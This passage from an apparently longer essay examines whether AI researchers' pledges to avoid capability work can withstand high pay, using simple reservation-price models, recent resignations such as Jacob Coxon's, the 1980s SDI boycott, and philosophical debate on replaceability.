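### How the promise changes after signing

A signer can also end up doing capability work without ever accepting a better offer. For example, she might take a safety post at a laboratory, where at first she tests models for dangerous behaviour. Then her team trains a model to avoid that behaviour, which also makes it more reliable for customers. The company asks her to repeat the training for every new release, and a year later she is managing part of the release schedule. Nobody has asked her to break her promise, and each task was much like the one before. She decides for herself whether each task counts as capability work, and her colleagues, her hopes of promotion and her unvested shares all give her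 reasons to decide that it does not.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic has reportedly worried about how large sums affect his staff's commitment to the company's mission. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic asks job candidates how they would feel if it abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares became worthless. One candidate admitted they would not be happy. Candidates face the question before they own any shares, so they lose nothing by giving a noble answer, and the same person may feel differently with several million dollars about to vest.

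The closest thing to a documented case concerns the 2018 weapons pledge. Google DeepMind, its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, and Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, all signed it. Turner (2026), in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, describes trying to hold the signers to it while he was a research scientist at the company. In February 2025 Google removed the bans on weapons and surveillance work from its AI principles. Hassabis co-wrote the announcement but later said in an interview that "nothing's changed about our principles". In 2026 Google agreed to supply its AI to the Pentagon under a contract that, by Turner's account, contains no binding limit on its use in autonomous weapons. Turner had asked Dean to take a stand, and believes Dean could have stopped the deal by threatening to leave.

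Turner resigned in June 2026. He argues that signers should have left, explained how staying was consistent with the pledge, or said that they no longer held to it. He thinks that staying silent makes everyone trust the next promise less.

Turner gives one side of a dispute. The signers promised not to "support" the development or use of such weapons, and a signer could argue that selling an army a general-purpose model doesn't count as support, or that he could do more good by staying. Turner has no evidence that pay kept anyone at Google, so his account is much better evidence of how promises change than of the effect of pay. Dean did leave that summer. In a note added to *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), a longer version of his own account, Turner counts Dean's departure as honouring the pledge but concedes that no public evidence connects it to the Pentagon deal. TNW cites a report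 that Dean left with three senior colleagues to start a company. Outsiders can't tell whether he left because of the pledge.

Tighter wording would help. A pledge could list the tasks it rules out, or require the signer to describe each new project to someone who owns no shares in the company and can tell her if she is fooling herself. Laboratories' secrecy rules would often hinder such conversations, and the signer would still have to seek them out.

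### What the conclusion depends on

The model gives each signer one fixed reservation price, but wealth probably raises it. Suppose a researcher would break her pledge only for an offer that multiplied her savings by six. With savings of $1 million, her price is $5 million. If a stock-market listing leaves her with $10 million, her price is $50 million, and in the second row of the table her chance of lasting three years rises from 6 to 92 per cent. Palazzolo's *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?*, published the day Anthropic's shares began trading, raised the related possibility that newly rich staff would leave. The protection wealth gives a pledge depends largely on luck and timing, and a doctoral student who signs one doesn't have it. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic IPO set to make thousands of employees millionaires* (2026) reports that options granted through 2023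 cost 52 cents a share on average to exercise, so a junior employee who joined early may now be richer than a senior one who joined just before the listing.

A researcher's price can also fall, for example after the birth of a child or a failed grant application. Fluctuation is a danger even if the average stays the same. If her price is $2.5 million half the time and $7.5 million the other half, instead of a constant $5 million, her chance of lasting three years in the first row drops from 58 to 40 per cent. The offers she accepts only because her price is low outnumber those she turns down only because it is high.

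Another reply is that people who sign may hold out for unusually large offers, or refuse any offer. If half of a group would never give in and the other half were like the researcher in the second row, 53 per cent of the group would still be keeping the pledge after three years and 50 per cent after ten, because nearly everyone willing to break it would have done so early. If the same size of offer would persuade every signer, they would keep leaving at a steady rate. Following a list of pledgers for ten years could distinguish these cases, but nobody has done so. Signing requires no sacrifice, so a signature alone does little to separate people who would refuse any offer from people who have not yet had a good one.

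Breaking a public promise is also embarrassing, which raises the sum a laboratory must offer. In the second row, a researcher needs a reservation price of about $12.6 million to have an even chance of keeping her pledge for three years. If she would otherwise break it for $5 million, avoiding the embarrassment would have to be worth $7.6 million to her. A famous scientist might well value avoiding an essay like Turner's that highly. For a signer whom nobody is watching, avoiding embarrassment may be worth almost nothing, and anyone who can redefine capability work may escape it altogether.

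A public pledge may do more good by discouraging recruiters. If they stop approaching a known pledger and she gets one offer every two years instead of two a year, her chance of keeping the pledge in the second row rises from 6 to 50 per cent, even though her convictions haven't changed. Recruiters who think anyone will accept a high enough offer would be harder to discourage.

For high pay to wear down a pledge, the offers must also continue. Huxiu argues that companies pay such sums for whichever skill is scarcest, according to what they would lose if a rival hired the person, and that the premium shifts to other skills when the shortage does. The premium also depends on technology companies' cash flow, which their spending on data centres is straining. A three-year pledge made now has to be kept in the present market, but a lifelong one might outlast it.

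The view concerns only pledges without backing, so its advocates can accept that people could keep pledges backed by money or a secure job. *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly* applies similar reasoning to a laboratory that halts capability work. Staff who lose out from the halt may leave and do the same work for a competitor, so the essay recommends that companies give them early warning, other projects or several years of paid time off.

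## The view that conviction can outlast high pay

People who think conviction can outlast high pay doubt that every researcher would break a pledge for enough money, and they expect pledgers to be especially hard to buy. Someone who volunteers to give up the best-paid work in her field probably cares less about money than her colleagues do, or more about the danger. She would have to explain a change of mind to the people she told about her promise, and many of her friends may have made the same one. If she has already given up a large sum, others have good reason to believe her.

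### How conviction sets the price

Mara's example measured conviction in dollars, and on that measure caring twice as much bought her only about one more year. This may underrate conviction if a researcher's price also depends on her wealth. Economists often assume that the benefit of extra money depends on the proportion by which it increases a person's wealth. On that assumption, a researcher with savings S accepts an offer worth W when

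ln((S + W)/S) > V,

where V is the strength of her objection to the work. Her reservation price is therefore

R = S(e^V − 1).

The illustrative researcher described earlier, who has $1 million in savings and would break her pledge only for an offer that multiplied them by six, has a V of 1.79 and a price of $5 million. If she objected twice as strongly, her price would be $35 million. In the market described earlier, where she gets two offers a year and the smallest is $3 million, her chance of keeping the pledge for three years would rise from 6 to 86 per cent. An offer that started at $1 million and grew by half each year would take almost nine years to reach $35 million, compared with four to reach $5 million.

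Under the same formula, doubt can sharply lower a researcher's price. If the researcher with a price of $35 million came to object a quarter less strongly, her price would fall to about $14 million. So the view requires convictions that start strong and stay that way. A pledger may come to doubt for reasons other than greed, such as thinking that she could do more good inside a laboratory.

Colleagues can strengthen her objection or weaken it. The economists George Akerlof and Rachel Kranton argued in 2000 that people feel psychological discomfort when they act against the norms of a group they identify with. For a pledger whose friends have all signed, that discomfort adds to V. But friends can share her fears without having made the pledge. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning that AI could kill everyone. Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, who both lead safety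 teams at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him while still working there, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. Marks wrote that more senior employees are more concerned, and that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

Hubinger and Marks work on safety, so they could have stayed without breaking a pledge against capability work. Still, a researcher may find it easier to keep coming to work when the thoughtful, worried people around her do. She needs friends who have stopped, and is less likely to find them in a lab.

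### Forgone pay as a sign of sincerity

Giving up money is more convincing evidence that someone thinks AI is dangerous than simply saying so. The economist Michael Spence explained why in a 1973 paper on job applicants. He showed that an act that takes money or effort can reveal a hidden quality in a person if it is worthwhile only for people who have that quality. In his example, employers could treat education as a sign of ability if able people found it easier to get.

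A researcher who resigns gives up money. In return, she gets to stop doing the work, and she may benefit from being believed, which might bring attention, invitations to speak or a job at a charity. Resigning makes sense for her only if these benefits together are worth more to her than the money. If she gives up $2 million and being believed is worth $0.5 million to her (both figures are illustrative), stopping the work must be worth more than $1.5 million to her.

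Giving up money is weaker evidence of conviction when the person is rich. Losing $2 million is a much smaller sacrifice for someone with $50 million than for someone with $3 million, so the loss should be judged against what the person has left. People also resign in anger or exhaustion without adding up what they are losing.

A bigger limitation is that money a researcher has already lost does not hold her to a promise. If she joins another laboratory a year later, she does not lose the forfeited shares again, and the new employer will give her a fresh grant. A deposit that she would lose by breaking the pledge would deter her for as long as the pledge lasted. Forfeiting shares may even make the pledge less secure, because it leaves her poorer, and in the formula above a researcher with half the savings has half the price. Forgone pay is good evidence of what she believed when she left,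 but much weaker evidence of what she will do in three years.

### Jacob Coxon

Coxon, a 27-year-old British mathematician who studied at Cambridge, spent about three years on pretraining research, among the clearest examples of capability work, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He moved to Anthropic earlier in 2026 because of its reputation for taking safety more seriously, according to RMF24's *„Igrają z naszym życiem”. Matematyk bije na alarm ws. sztucznej inteligencji*, a Polish report that draws on The Wall Street Journal. His first departure therefore took him from one frontier laboratory to another to do the same kind of work.

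He announced his second departure on X on 8 September, accusing both companies of racing towards self-improving AI. He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not grasped the stakes, while people at Anthropic understood the risks but believed they had to get there first because nobody else would behave responsibly. He was hopeful about agreements between American laboratories but much less so about avoiding a global race, which he thought might require costly steps such as a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities.

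Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* printed a long Turkish translation of the post. In the post, Coxon urges researchers at the laboratories to think about what the next few years will feel like and to consider using the moment to demand different conditions, but he makes no promise about his own future work.

He left Anthropic after four months. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that staff there had to stay for six months before any shares vested, so he left with none. He presented this as a reason to believe him, since he no longer had anything to gain by talking up the company's value. Mills points out that other researchers who resigned over safety, particularly from Google, had worked at their companies for years and had presumably collected their shares.

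Coxon has not said how large his award was. The unvested stock units that Anthropic's staff held in September averaged about $5 million per person at their grant-date value, or about $16 million at the November listing price. If his award was average and vested over four years, an eighth of it would have become his after six months, worth roughly $0.6 million at the grant value or $2 million at the listing price. He gave it up when, as Nolan reports, the company was said to be aiming to list within weeks, at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion.

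He could have waited two months, collected the shares and then published the same post. By leaving when he did, he gave up something like $0.3 million to $1 million a month, on top of his salary, that he would have received by staying in his job. Few people who were only after attention would have done that. He may have thought that the weeks after the Hugging Face break-in were the best time to speak, but that explanation also assumes he meant what he said.

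But Coxon still held OpenAI shares, which would have been worth several million dollars if he received roughly the company's average award during his time there. Resigning would have been much harder for a colleague whose only wealth was an unvested Anthropic grant.

On 9 November, the political scientist Robert Reich interviewed Coxon at Stanford University and asked why he had kept his shares in OpenAI, a company Coxon accused of gambling with people's lives. Coxon agreed that the shares were "blood money" but said he liked money, according to NDTV. He said he would give them away if he thought it would change anything. Reich suggested that giving them away would give him more moral credibility, and Coxon replied that Reich could also stop asking the question.

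People on social media ridiculed him, and a few days later he changed his mind. Boursorama's *"Dingue" de voir l'IA aux mains de géants privés* (2026) reports that on 19 November he told AFP he had committed to giving all the proceeds of his shares to AI safety organisations. He did not say which ones. The report gives no date for the gift and mentions no legally binding arrangement. He may not be able to sell many of his shares until OpenAI goes public, which the company plans to do in 2027, so he could still change his mind again.

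The episode supports the claim that taking a stand publicly makes it harder to go back on. Reich's questions and the mockery that followed seem to have done in days what Coxon's own discomfort had not done in two months. This was possible only because he was famous. His resignation post had over 115 million views by the day after he published it, and a researcher who resigned privately would have faced neither the questions nor the mockery.

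Keeping the shares was not clear evidence of insincerity either. OpenAI would probably be worth less if governments slowed AI development as Coxon wanted, so while he held the shares he was arguing against his own financial interest. Giving them away removes the suspicion that he wants the company to succeed, but also removes savings that could have supported him outside the industry. The recipients would also have an awkward interest in OpenAI's success, since the value of the gift depends on the company's share price.

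At Stanford he also said he was not sure that leaving had been right. He was not convinced that he was having more impact than he would have had doing safety research at Anthropic, and he did not rule out going back. Safety research at a laboratory would not in itself break a restraint pledge, and he had not made one. Still, within two months he had become less sure of the decision that cost him his shares, although he remained as worried about AI as before. He did not mention pay as a reason to return.

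By 19 November he was speaking to protesters outside Anthropic's headquarters, who wanted a ban on AI that develops further AI. He planned to work for a nonprofit, perhaps on forecasting. The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026), an English version of the AFP interview, quotes him as saying that he would ideally do safety research but that there was not enough time, because slowing the companies down had become a political problem. It's too early to say whether he will stay out, because only ten weeks had passed since he resigned, reporters around the world had been following him throughout, and he had not yet started a new job.

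### Other public departures

Daniel Kokotajlo has been out of the laboratories for longer. When he refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement in 2024, he risked losing vested equity that The New York Times put at about $1.7 million. OpenAI dropped its threat to cancel the equity within weeks, so he probably did not lose the money. His decision is just as informative, because he could not have known that when he refused. He was still bound by the confidentiality terms he had accepted on joining, but he took on no new ones.

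Kokotajlo then joined other current and former laboratory staff in calling for the right to warn the public about AI risks. He founded the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, and in 2025 he and several co-authors published *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI systems take over AI research. He has clearly held to his concerns. But he had worked on governance and forecasting at OpenAI, so he had no capability work to give up, and the laboratories presumably never competed for him as they do for people who train models. His new job is also close to his old one, whereas a pretraining researcher who leaves has to find a new subject as well as a new employer.

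Two researchers resigned publicly within days of each other in February 2026. One of them, Mrinank Sharma, had led a team at Anthropic that studied safeguards against misuse. He wrote in an open letter that the world was in peril and that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was for people to act on their values. He planned to return to Britain and hoped to study poetry. He had been at Anthropic for more than two years, so some of his shares had probably vested, but he gave up the rest nine months before the listing.

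Zoë Hitzig, an economist and poet, left OpenAI after two years because the company had begun testing advertisements in ChatGPT. In an essay in The New York Times, she argued that people had told the chatbot intimate things and that a business dependent on advertising would be tempted to exploit them. She proposed other ways to pay for the service. Her objection was to how OpenAI made its money and did not depend on whether its models kept improving.

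Neither Sharma nor Hitzig has said how much equity they left behind. Sharma's plan to study poetry would keep him away from capability work while he pursued it, but he could drop it more easily than a promise. Apparently none of the four has publicly promised not to do capability work again, so none would be breaking a pledge by later taking a job at a laboratory. They left for four different reasons, and only Coxon was giving up a career in making models more powerful.

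### The physicists who refused "Star Wars" money

In the 1980s, large numbers of American physicists pledged not to seek or accept money from the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). President Ronald Reagan had announced the programme, which critics called "Star Wars", in 1983 to develop defences against nuclear missiles, and its managers wanted universities to do some of the research. In 1985 physicists at Cornell University and the University of Illinois separately drafted pledges, then combined their campaigns. They thought that the defences could not work as advertised, that attempting them would speed up the arms race, and that the money would bring military secrecy to universities.

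By May 1986 about 6,500 academic scientists and engineers had signed, by the organisers' count, including more than half of the professors in the country's twenty leading physics departments. This weakens the claim that signers are unusual people, because a promise made by most of a leading department can't depend on a few exceptionally principled members. Signers could also see that colleagues in their own departments had made the same commitment, a kind of support that Coxon did not have at Anthropic.

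The SDI office that paid for basic research planned to spend about $100 million in 1986, though not all of it at universities. It said it had received more than 2,000 proposals from academics, many more than it could fund. Thousands of researchers had pledged not to take this money, and thousands of others applied for it. The two totals aren't directly comparable, since graduate students signed the pledge and several people might put their names to one proposal.

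The boycott is a weaker test of whether conviction can outlast high pay, because SDI offered research grants, which might buy equipment, pay students and add some summer salary but would not make a professor rich. Many of the signers worked on particle physics or astronomy and had support from civilian agencies, so SDI had little to offer them. Signing was a bigger sacrifice for people in optics, lasers or computing, but the overall count does not separate them. Signers may also have risked losing other Pentagon funding, because a senior official there, Donald Hicks, said in 1986 that he saw no reason to fund scientists who publicly opposed the department's aims.

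Whether the signers kept their word is unclear. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of the signatures with later lists of SDI grants, though it would be possible. The SDI office also placed much of its research through other military agencies, so a signer who took a Navy grant would have had to ask whether the money came from SDI. The pledge did not have to last long, as the government replaced SDI with a more modest programme in 1993.

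The physicists' pledge was easier to apply than a pledge not to advance AI capabilities. They refused money from a single named programme, so a signer only had to know who was funding a project to know whether the pledge covered it. An AI researcher who pledges not to do capability work has to judge each project for herself, as in the case of the safety researcher who gradually moves into managing releases.

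### People who leave no record

The best-known example of lasting conviction in science is probably Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who left the atomic bomb project in late 1944 after learning that Germany had given up its own. He kept away from weapons work for the next sixty years, spent his career on medical physics and campaigning against nuclear weapons, and won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. People remember him because almost none of his colleagues did the same, so his persistence is weak evidence of whether the others' conviction would have lasted if they had left.

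Newspapers select AI researchers in a similar way. Suppose that 30 people leave the laboratories in a year because they object to the work, and only five say so publicly. If those five stay out and 15 of the other 25 join a different laboratory, the public record will show that everyone stayed out, although half of the 30 went back. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has counted the people who leave quietly. Coxon himself would have been one of them when he moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, because he did not announce then that he was resigning on principle.

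People who share the leavers' beliefs but stay are easier to find. Six weeks after hundreds of Anthropic's employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, The Wall Street Journal still described Coxon as one of the first people to leave the company over fears about AI, according to RMF24. Comparing signers with leavers is a little unfair, because many signers think they do more good by staying. But it gives a sense of how rarely people who worry about AI quit over it.

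The uncounted cases also include some that support the view. A doctoral student who decides never to apply to a laboratory, or a professor who deletes a recruiter's message, is keeping a private pledge. There could be many such people, and they may be more committed than those who write open letters. They may also have had fewer tempting offers, and because their pledges are private, they wouldn't be publicly embarrassed if they gave in.

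In the model of repeated offers, a pledger's record is stronger evidence of conviction if laboratories have tried to hire her. If one signer in ten would refuse any sum, and each of the others has a 6 per cent chance of keeping the pledge through three years of offers, about 64 per cent of those still keeping it after three years would be people who would refuse any sum. If the laboratories had made no offers in that time, the share would still be 10 per cent. Kokotajlo has now been away from OpenAI for more than two years, which would be considerable evidence of conviction if the laboratories had spent that time trying to hire him to build models.

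## The view that abstaining changes little because someone else takes the job

When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, he conceded that his leaving would not by itself slow the race between laboratories, but he hoped to add an insider's voice to the warnings, according to Indulge Express' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*. Others think resigning achieves even less. If a laboratory hires the next candidate, a researcher who keeps a restraint pledge gives up a fortune while the models improve on much the same schedule.

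This is the replaceability argument, and it combines up to four claims:

1. If a researcher refuses or leaves a capability job, the laboratory fills the post.
2. The replacement does nearly the same work, nearly as well.
3. The replacement cares less about the risks of AI.
4. Only outcomes count, so it doesn't matter who does the work.

People use these claims to argue either that a pledge is pointless or that it does harm. The first conclusion follows only if the laboratory can find someone about as good and only outcomes matter. The second also requires the replacement to be less careful and to have enough influence for that to matter, since an engineer who never has a say in safety decisions does much the same damage whether or not she worries about AI.

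### What one person adds

William MacAskill (2013), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, imagines a graduate, Sophie, who could save ten lives a week as a charity worker. If she turned down the job, a slightly less efficient applicant would take it and save nine. By taking it, Sophie therefore saves one additional life a week.

MacAskill applies the same reasoning to harmful jobs. If Sophie refused to work as an engineer for a petrochemical company, someone else would take the job and the company would emit just as much carbon dioxide. If she took it, she could give much of her salary to charity and might find ways to reduce the emissions. He concludes that it is often better to take a well-paid but "morally controversial" job and donate the money than to take a harmless job that pays less.

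This argument supports a capability researcher less than it seems to. In MacAskill's example, Sophie takes the job to give the money away, whereas a researcher who keeps her pay can claim only that she does no more harm than her replacement. MacAskill also doesn't defend taking what he calls reprehensible careers, such as child trafficking, even to fund charity. Someone who fears, as Evan Hubinger does, that AI could kill everyone may wonder whether capability work is one of them.

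One of MacAskill's main examples is Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis and used the profits to save 1,200 Jews. Schindler deliberately ran the factories less efficiently than another manager would have. A capability researcher who does her best work, as her bonus and promotion require, is not holding back her employer's output as Schindler did.

Benjamin Todd, who founded the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours with MacAskill, found a problem with the subtraction. In *Which ethical careers make a difference?* (2012), he points out that one replacement leads to another, because the person who takes the job leaves a gap elsewhere. Suppose, for illustration, that four researchers would produce 100, 95, 90 and 70 units of capability work a year at any laboratory. The best one signs a pledge and leaves the field. The second moves from a rival laboratory to take her job,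 the third from another laboratory to take his, and the fourth from a university to fill the last vacancy. The first laboratory loses only 5 units, but the field loses 30, the difference between the output of the researcher who left and that of the one who came in.

The chain of replacements can also reduce the effect of a pledge. If the pledger takes the only senior post at a safety nonprofit, the candidate she beat may go to a laboratory instead.

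Laboratories can fill posts. Meta replaced nearly all the research scientists it lost in a year, although the totals don't show whether the newcomers were as good. 80,000 Hours later grew wary of the replaceability argument, which it had helped to spread. Its 2015 article *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* advises that nobody should be confident that their impact is small without much more detailed analysis, of the kind the charity had done for doctors. It adds that people who suit a job well are probably not especially replaceable.

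### Influence inside a laboratory

The claim that pledges do harm depends on how much safety-minded people achieve by staying. In online debates among people who work on AI safety, critics of pledges argue that employees shape the culture around them, and that the average replacement would be slightly less competent but much less worried about risk. They think that if large numbers of worried researchers had left years ago, the laboratories would now disclose less, hide more of their problems and do less to support regulation. One guess is that such departures would slow the field by 1 per cent and cut its awareness of risk by 10 per cent, though nobody has measured either effect. The two figures are consistent only if replacements make up for nearly all the lost work but hardly any of the lost concern. Weighing them against each other also requires deciding how much awareness a month's delay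 is worth.

Some evidence suggests that insiders matter. More than a thousand of them signed *Pacing the Frontier*, and governments would probably have given less attention to the same statement from outsiders. Hubinger publicly agreed with Coxon and added that Anthropic had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026). If Hubinger had left years earlier, someone less worried might have had his job and said nothing.

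But insiders also fail, as Turner did when he tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. People also change when they stay. MacAskill concedes that someone who takes a high-paying job for good reasons may absorb the more selfish outlook of wealthy colleagues. He suggests that she declare her intentions so widely that breaking them would be deeply embarrassing, or even bind herself by a legal deed. His argument can make refusing a job look pointless, but he relies on something very like a public pledge to hold people to their intentions after they accept one.

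The argument for staying is mainly an objection to pledges never to work at a frontier laboratory. A signer who gives up only capability work can join a safety team at the same company and keep arguing with her colleagues. People who leave can also put the same effort into persuading the public. Daniel Kokotajlo's *AI 2027* reached a far larger audience than he could have had on OpenAI's governance team.

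### George and the chemical weapons job

The philosopher Bernard Williams argued against the idea that only outcomes count. In a case he published in 1973, which the University of Notre Dame's *Bernard Williams, “Against Utilitarianism”* retells, George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. He has poor health and small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job at a laboratory that researches chemical warfare. George says he is opposed to chemical warfare. The older man isn't keen on it either, but he says that the job will still exist if George refuses it, and that the other candidate would pursue the research with far more zeal.

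Williams thus grants that the laboratory will fill the post with someone keener than George, but he still thinks George has a strong reason to refuse. Pomona College's *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2021) separates two of Williams's complaints against utilitarianism, the theory that people should do whatever has the best consequences. The first is that utilitarianism makes people responsible for what others do, and the second is that thinking in utilitarian terms is incompatible with integrity. A restraint pledger who agrees with Williams can accept that her refusal delays nothing and still refuse, because she would be the one doing the work.

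MacAskill accepts Williams's judgment of George but thinks few people are in George's position. Many graduates have no deep commitment against the jobs on offer, and others have commitments that rest on a mistake. A campaigner who refuses an oil company job because she cares about the climate should reconsider if she could help the climate more by taking it. Friedrich Engels hated his job at a capitalist firm but kept it to support Karl Marx, and MacAskill thinks this showed more integrity than resigning would have.

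Someone who has signed a restraint pledge clearly has a commitment, so a critic could only say that it is mistaken. That criticism applies if she signed only to slow AI down and then learns that her refusal slows nothing, but not if she thinks the work itself is wrong. She has also given her word, and other signers may have given up jobs partly because of her pledge.

### "It makes no difference"

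Jonathan Glover, another philosopher, answered the excuse without giving up the idea that outcomes are what matter. His essay *It makes no difference whether or not I do it* (1975; published in Polish in 2003) considers a scientist who goes to work on chemical weapons. She admits it would be better if her country did no such research, but says, correctly, that someone else would do it if she didn't. Glover observes that a hired killer could say the same, since there is always somebody who will take the job.

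If ten people are qualified for the post, each can truthfully offer the excuse that one of the other nine would accept it. Companies can use this excuse too, and Coxon accused Anthropic's staff of justifying their racing in much the same way. In the translation that Yeniçağ printed, he asks laboratory researchers whether they should bow their heads and shrug that it is happening anyway.

Glover doesn't think this view can be answered by asking what would happen if everyone behaved this way. Following the philosopher David Lyons, he argues that the question has to describe the scientist's situation fully, including the fact that an equally qualified person would accept if she refused. The answer is then still that refusing changes little. A version of the test that ignores how others will behave can lead to disaster, such as one country disarming while its enemies stay armed. So ten people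 who each have a valid excuse can do great harm together, but that alone does not give any of them a reason to refuse.

Glover puts more weight on the side effects of refusing. A scientist who turns down a weapons job can look for a more useful project, which the person who takes the job would have been less likely to do. If she took it, colleagues who respect her judgment would think better of weapons research. A disappointed applicant only complains about the job market, but a scientist who refuses on principle slightly improves the moral climate of science and can campaign against the work without looking like a hypocrite. Glover writes that "acts of moral independence help to create a climate where social pressures are less".

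Glover also considers a scientist who takes the job and works slowly on purpose, much as Schindler did. She would have to deceive her employer every day, and he doubts that people can confine that much dishonesty to one part of their lives. She might also come to despise herself.

These effects can compound. Glover calls this kind of feedback a spiral, as when people sell a currency and others lose confidence and sell too. If each public refusal prompts an average of 0.2 others (an illustrative figure), one refusal eventually leads to an average of 1.25 in total, including the original. But Glover admits that side effects don't always settle the matter. A refusal by someone as famous as Bertrand Russell could matter enormously, while an unknown scientist with a large family and no other prospects might influence nobody. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021) summarizes his position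 as the view that an act that makes no difference isn't wrong, but that such acts are rarer than people think.

A researcher on a large team may instead excuse her work by saying that her contribution is too small to matter. Glover imagines 100 bandits who each steal one bean from each of 100 villagers' bowls. No villager would notice one missing bean, but together the bandits take everyone's lunch. Glover holds each bandit responsible for a hundredth of the harm, which is one whole lunch. By the same reasoning, one of 100 people who train a dangerous model is responsible for a hundredth of the danger, unless someone else would have taken her place.

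### What the public infers from people who stay

A replacement can do a researcher's work but can't reproduce the effect that her staying has on other people's beliefs. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* suggests that the public may underestimate the risks because the researchers who know the technology best keep building it. According to Coxon, people commonly ask why these researchers are still building it if they really believe it is so dangerous. A legislator deciding whether to regulate AI could reasonably ask the same thing. When a worried researcher leaves publicly and is replaced, the laboratory has as many employees as before, but one fewer whose continued work seems to contradict her warnings.

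Most resignations don't have this effect, because outsiders can't tell an unexplained resignation from an ordinary job change. Even public ones may be ignored. Fortune (2026) counts Coxon's as at least the fifth notable safety-motivated departure or mass statement from the frontier laboratories since 2023, and the earlier ones attracted much less attention. It lists Hubinger's public response among the differences this time. Coxon's resignation was therefore more persuasive partly because Hubinger, who agreed with him, had stayed.

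### High pay and easy replacement

A laboratory that could get nearly the same work for $1 million would have little reason to offer a researcher $20 million, so an offer that large suggests that its managers expect the next-best candidate to be a good deal worse. The recruiter who thought that so few people could build a large foundation model was describing the same scarcity. The replaceability argument is therefore least convincing for the researchers to whom laboratories offer the most money.

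High pay suggests that someone is hard to replace only if it was offered to that person in particular. Most of the fortunes from Anthropic's listing came from the rise in its share price. An administrator who joined early may now be a multimillionaire, although nobody at Anthropic ever thought she would be that hard to replace.

MacAskill has another explanation for high pay in controversial jobs, which is that fewer people want them. He also says that such jobs attract more applicants than there are posts, so someone else will always accept. Both can be true if employers raise pay until enough people apply, but then each refusal makes hiring slightly more expensive. When a qualified person withdraws for good, pay rises a little, which attracts some newcomers and leads laboratories to hire slightly fewer people. In a simple market, the number of filled posts falls by

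d/(s + d),

where s is the percentage by which the number of willing people grows when pay rises by 1 per cent, and d is the percentage by which the number of posts shrinks. Suppose that d is 0.5. If skills are easy to find and s is 2, one withdrawal removes a fifth of a post. If they are scarce and s is 0.2, it removes about 0.7 of a post. A laboratory that would pay any price to fill a post has a d of zero, and it always finds someone as long as higher pay attracts anyone at all, though perhaps not someone as able. These figures are illustrative.

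People who think researchers are easy to replace can reply that high pay reflects rivalry between laboratories. A laboratory that hires a researcher gains her work and also keeps it from a competitor. If each benefit is worth $4 million to the laboratory, it might pay her $8 million, although the field would lose only $4 million of work if she joined neither laboratory. Hiring a famous researcher also attracts investors and other recruits, most of whom would otherwise have gone to another laboratory.

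Speed can also explain high pay. A three-month lead may be worth a fortune to a company, even if its rivals would release a similar model three months later. But this explanation also strengthens the case for a pledge by a researcher at the leading laboratory, because many people who want restraint want more time, and a three-month delay would give them some. Her refusal causes that delay only if no rival is close behind. Otherwise it mostly changes which company is ahead.

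### How the argument weakens a pledge

High pay raises the cost of keeping a pledge, and the replaceability argument lowers the benefit a researcher expects from keeping it. The illustrative researcher with $1 million in savings has an objection of strength V = 1.79, which gives her a reservation price of $5 million. Suppose half of V comes from what she thinks her refusal prevents, and half from not wanting to do the work herself. If she becomes convinced that a replacement would do 90 per cent of what she would have done, the first half shrinks by 90 per cent, so V falls to about 0.99 and her reservation price to about $1.7 million.

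If she gets two offers a year and the smallest is $1 million, her chance of keeping the pledge for three years falls from 58 to 6 per cent. Laboratories would have to triple all their offers to reduce it as much. If, like George, she objected only to doing the work herself, her price would stay at $5 million. If she cared only about results, it would fall to about $200,000, and she would accept the first offer.

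The argument is also easy to adopt, because a researcher who wants the job doesn't have to change her mind about the danger or take back anything she has said. If she is wrong, she is unlikely to find out, because nobody can observe what the laboratory would have done without her. A large offer gives her a strong motive to believe the argument just when she needs to judge it fairly. According to a critique of MacAskill on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's blog, people can also feel wholly responsible for the good they do with their earnings but less responsible for the harm, because they share that responsibility with their colleagues.

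According to Pomona College, Glover's essay ends with a related worry. If people widely believed that a harmful act is acceptable whenever someone else would do it anyway, they would use the belief to excuse terrible things, so there may be a case for keeping it secret. AI researchers already know the argument. A pledge could still ask signers to promise not to do the work themselves, whoever else does it. But someone who signs only to slow AI down could not honestly say she signed because she objects to doing the work herself.

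## The view that employers and funders must pay for restraint

A researcher who keeps a restraint pledge bears the cost herself, but if slower AI development makes the world safer, nearly all of the benefit goes to other people. People who want employers and funders to back pledges think this is unfair. In the worked example, a researcher gave up $9.2 million over four years by choosing a nonprofit over a laboratory. A thousand researchers like her would give up $9.2 billion, about $27 per person in the United States, or less than $7 a year. If the public would gladly pay that for more time to make AI safe, it is hard to see why a thousand people should pay all of it.

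Fewer people will also pledge if they must bear the cost themselves. Economists expect people to supply too little of anything whose benefits go mostly to others. A researcher with a mortgage and moderate worries about AI may sensibly decline to sign, even if she would gladly give up capability work for a secure job elsewhere. Without financial support, pledges will mostly attract people who are very committed or already rich.

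The argument depends on restraint slowing AI down. If a laboratory can replace each researcher who leaves with someone nearly as good, the funder pays a great deal for a very short delay.

### How backing changes a reservation price

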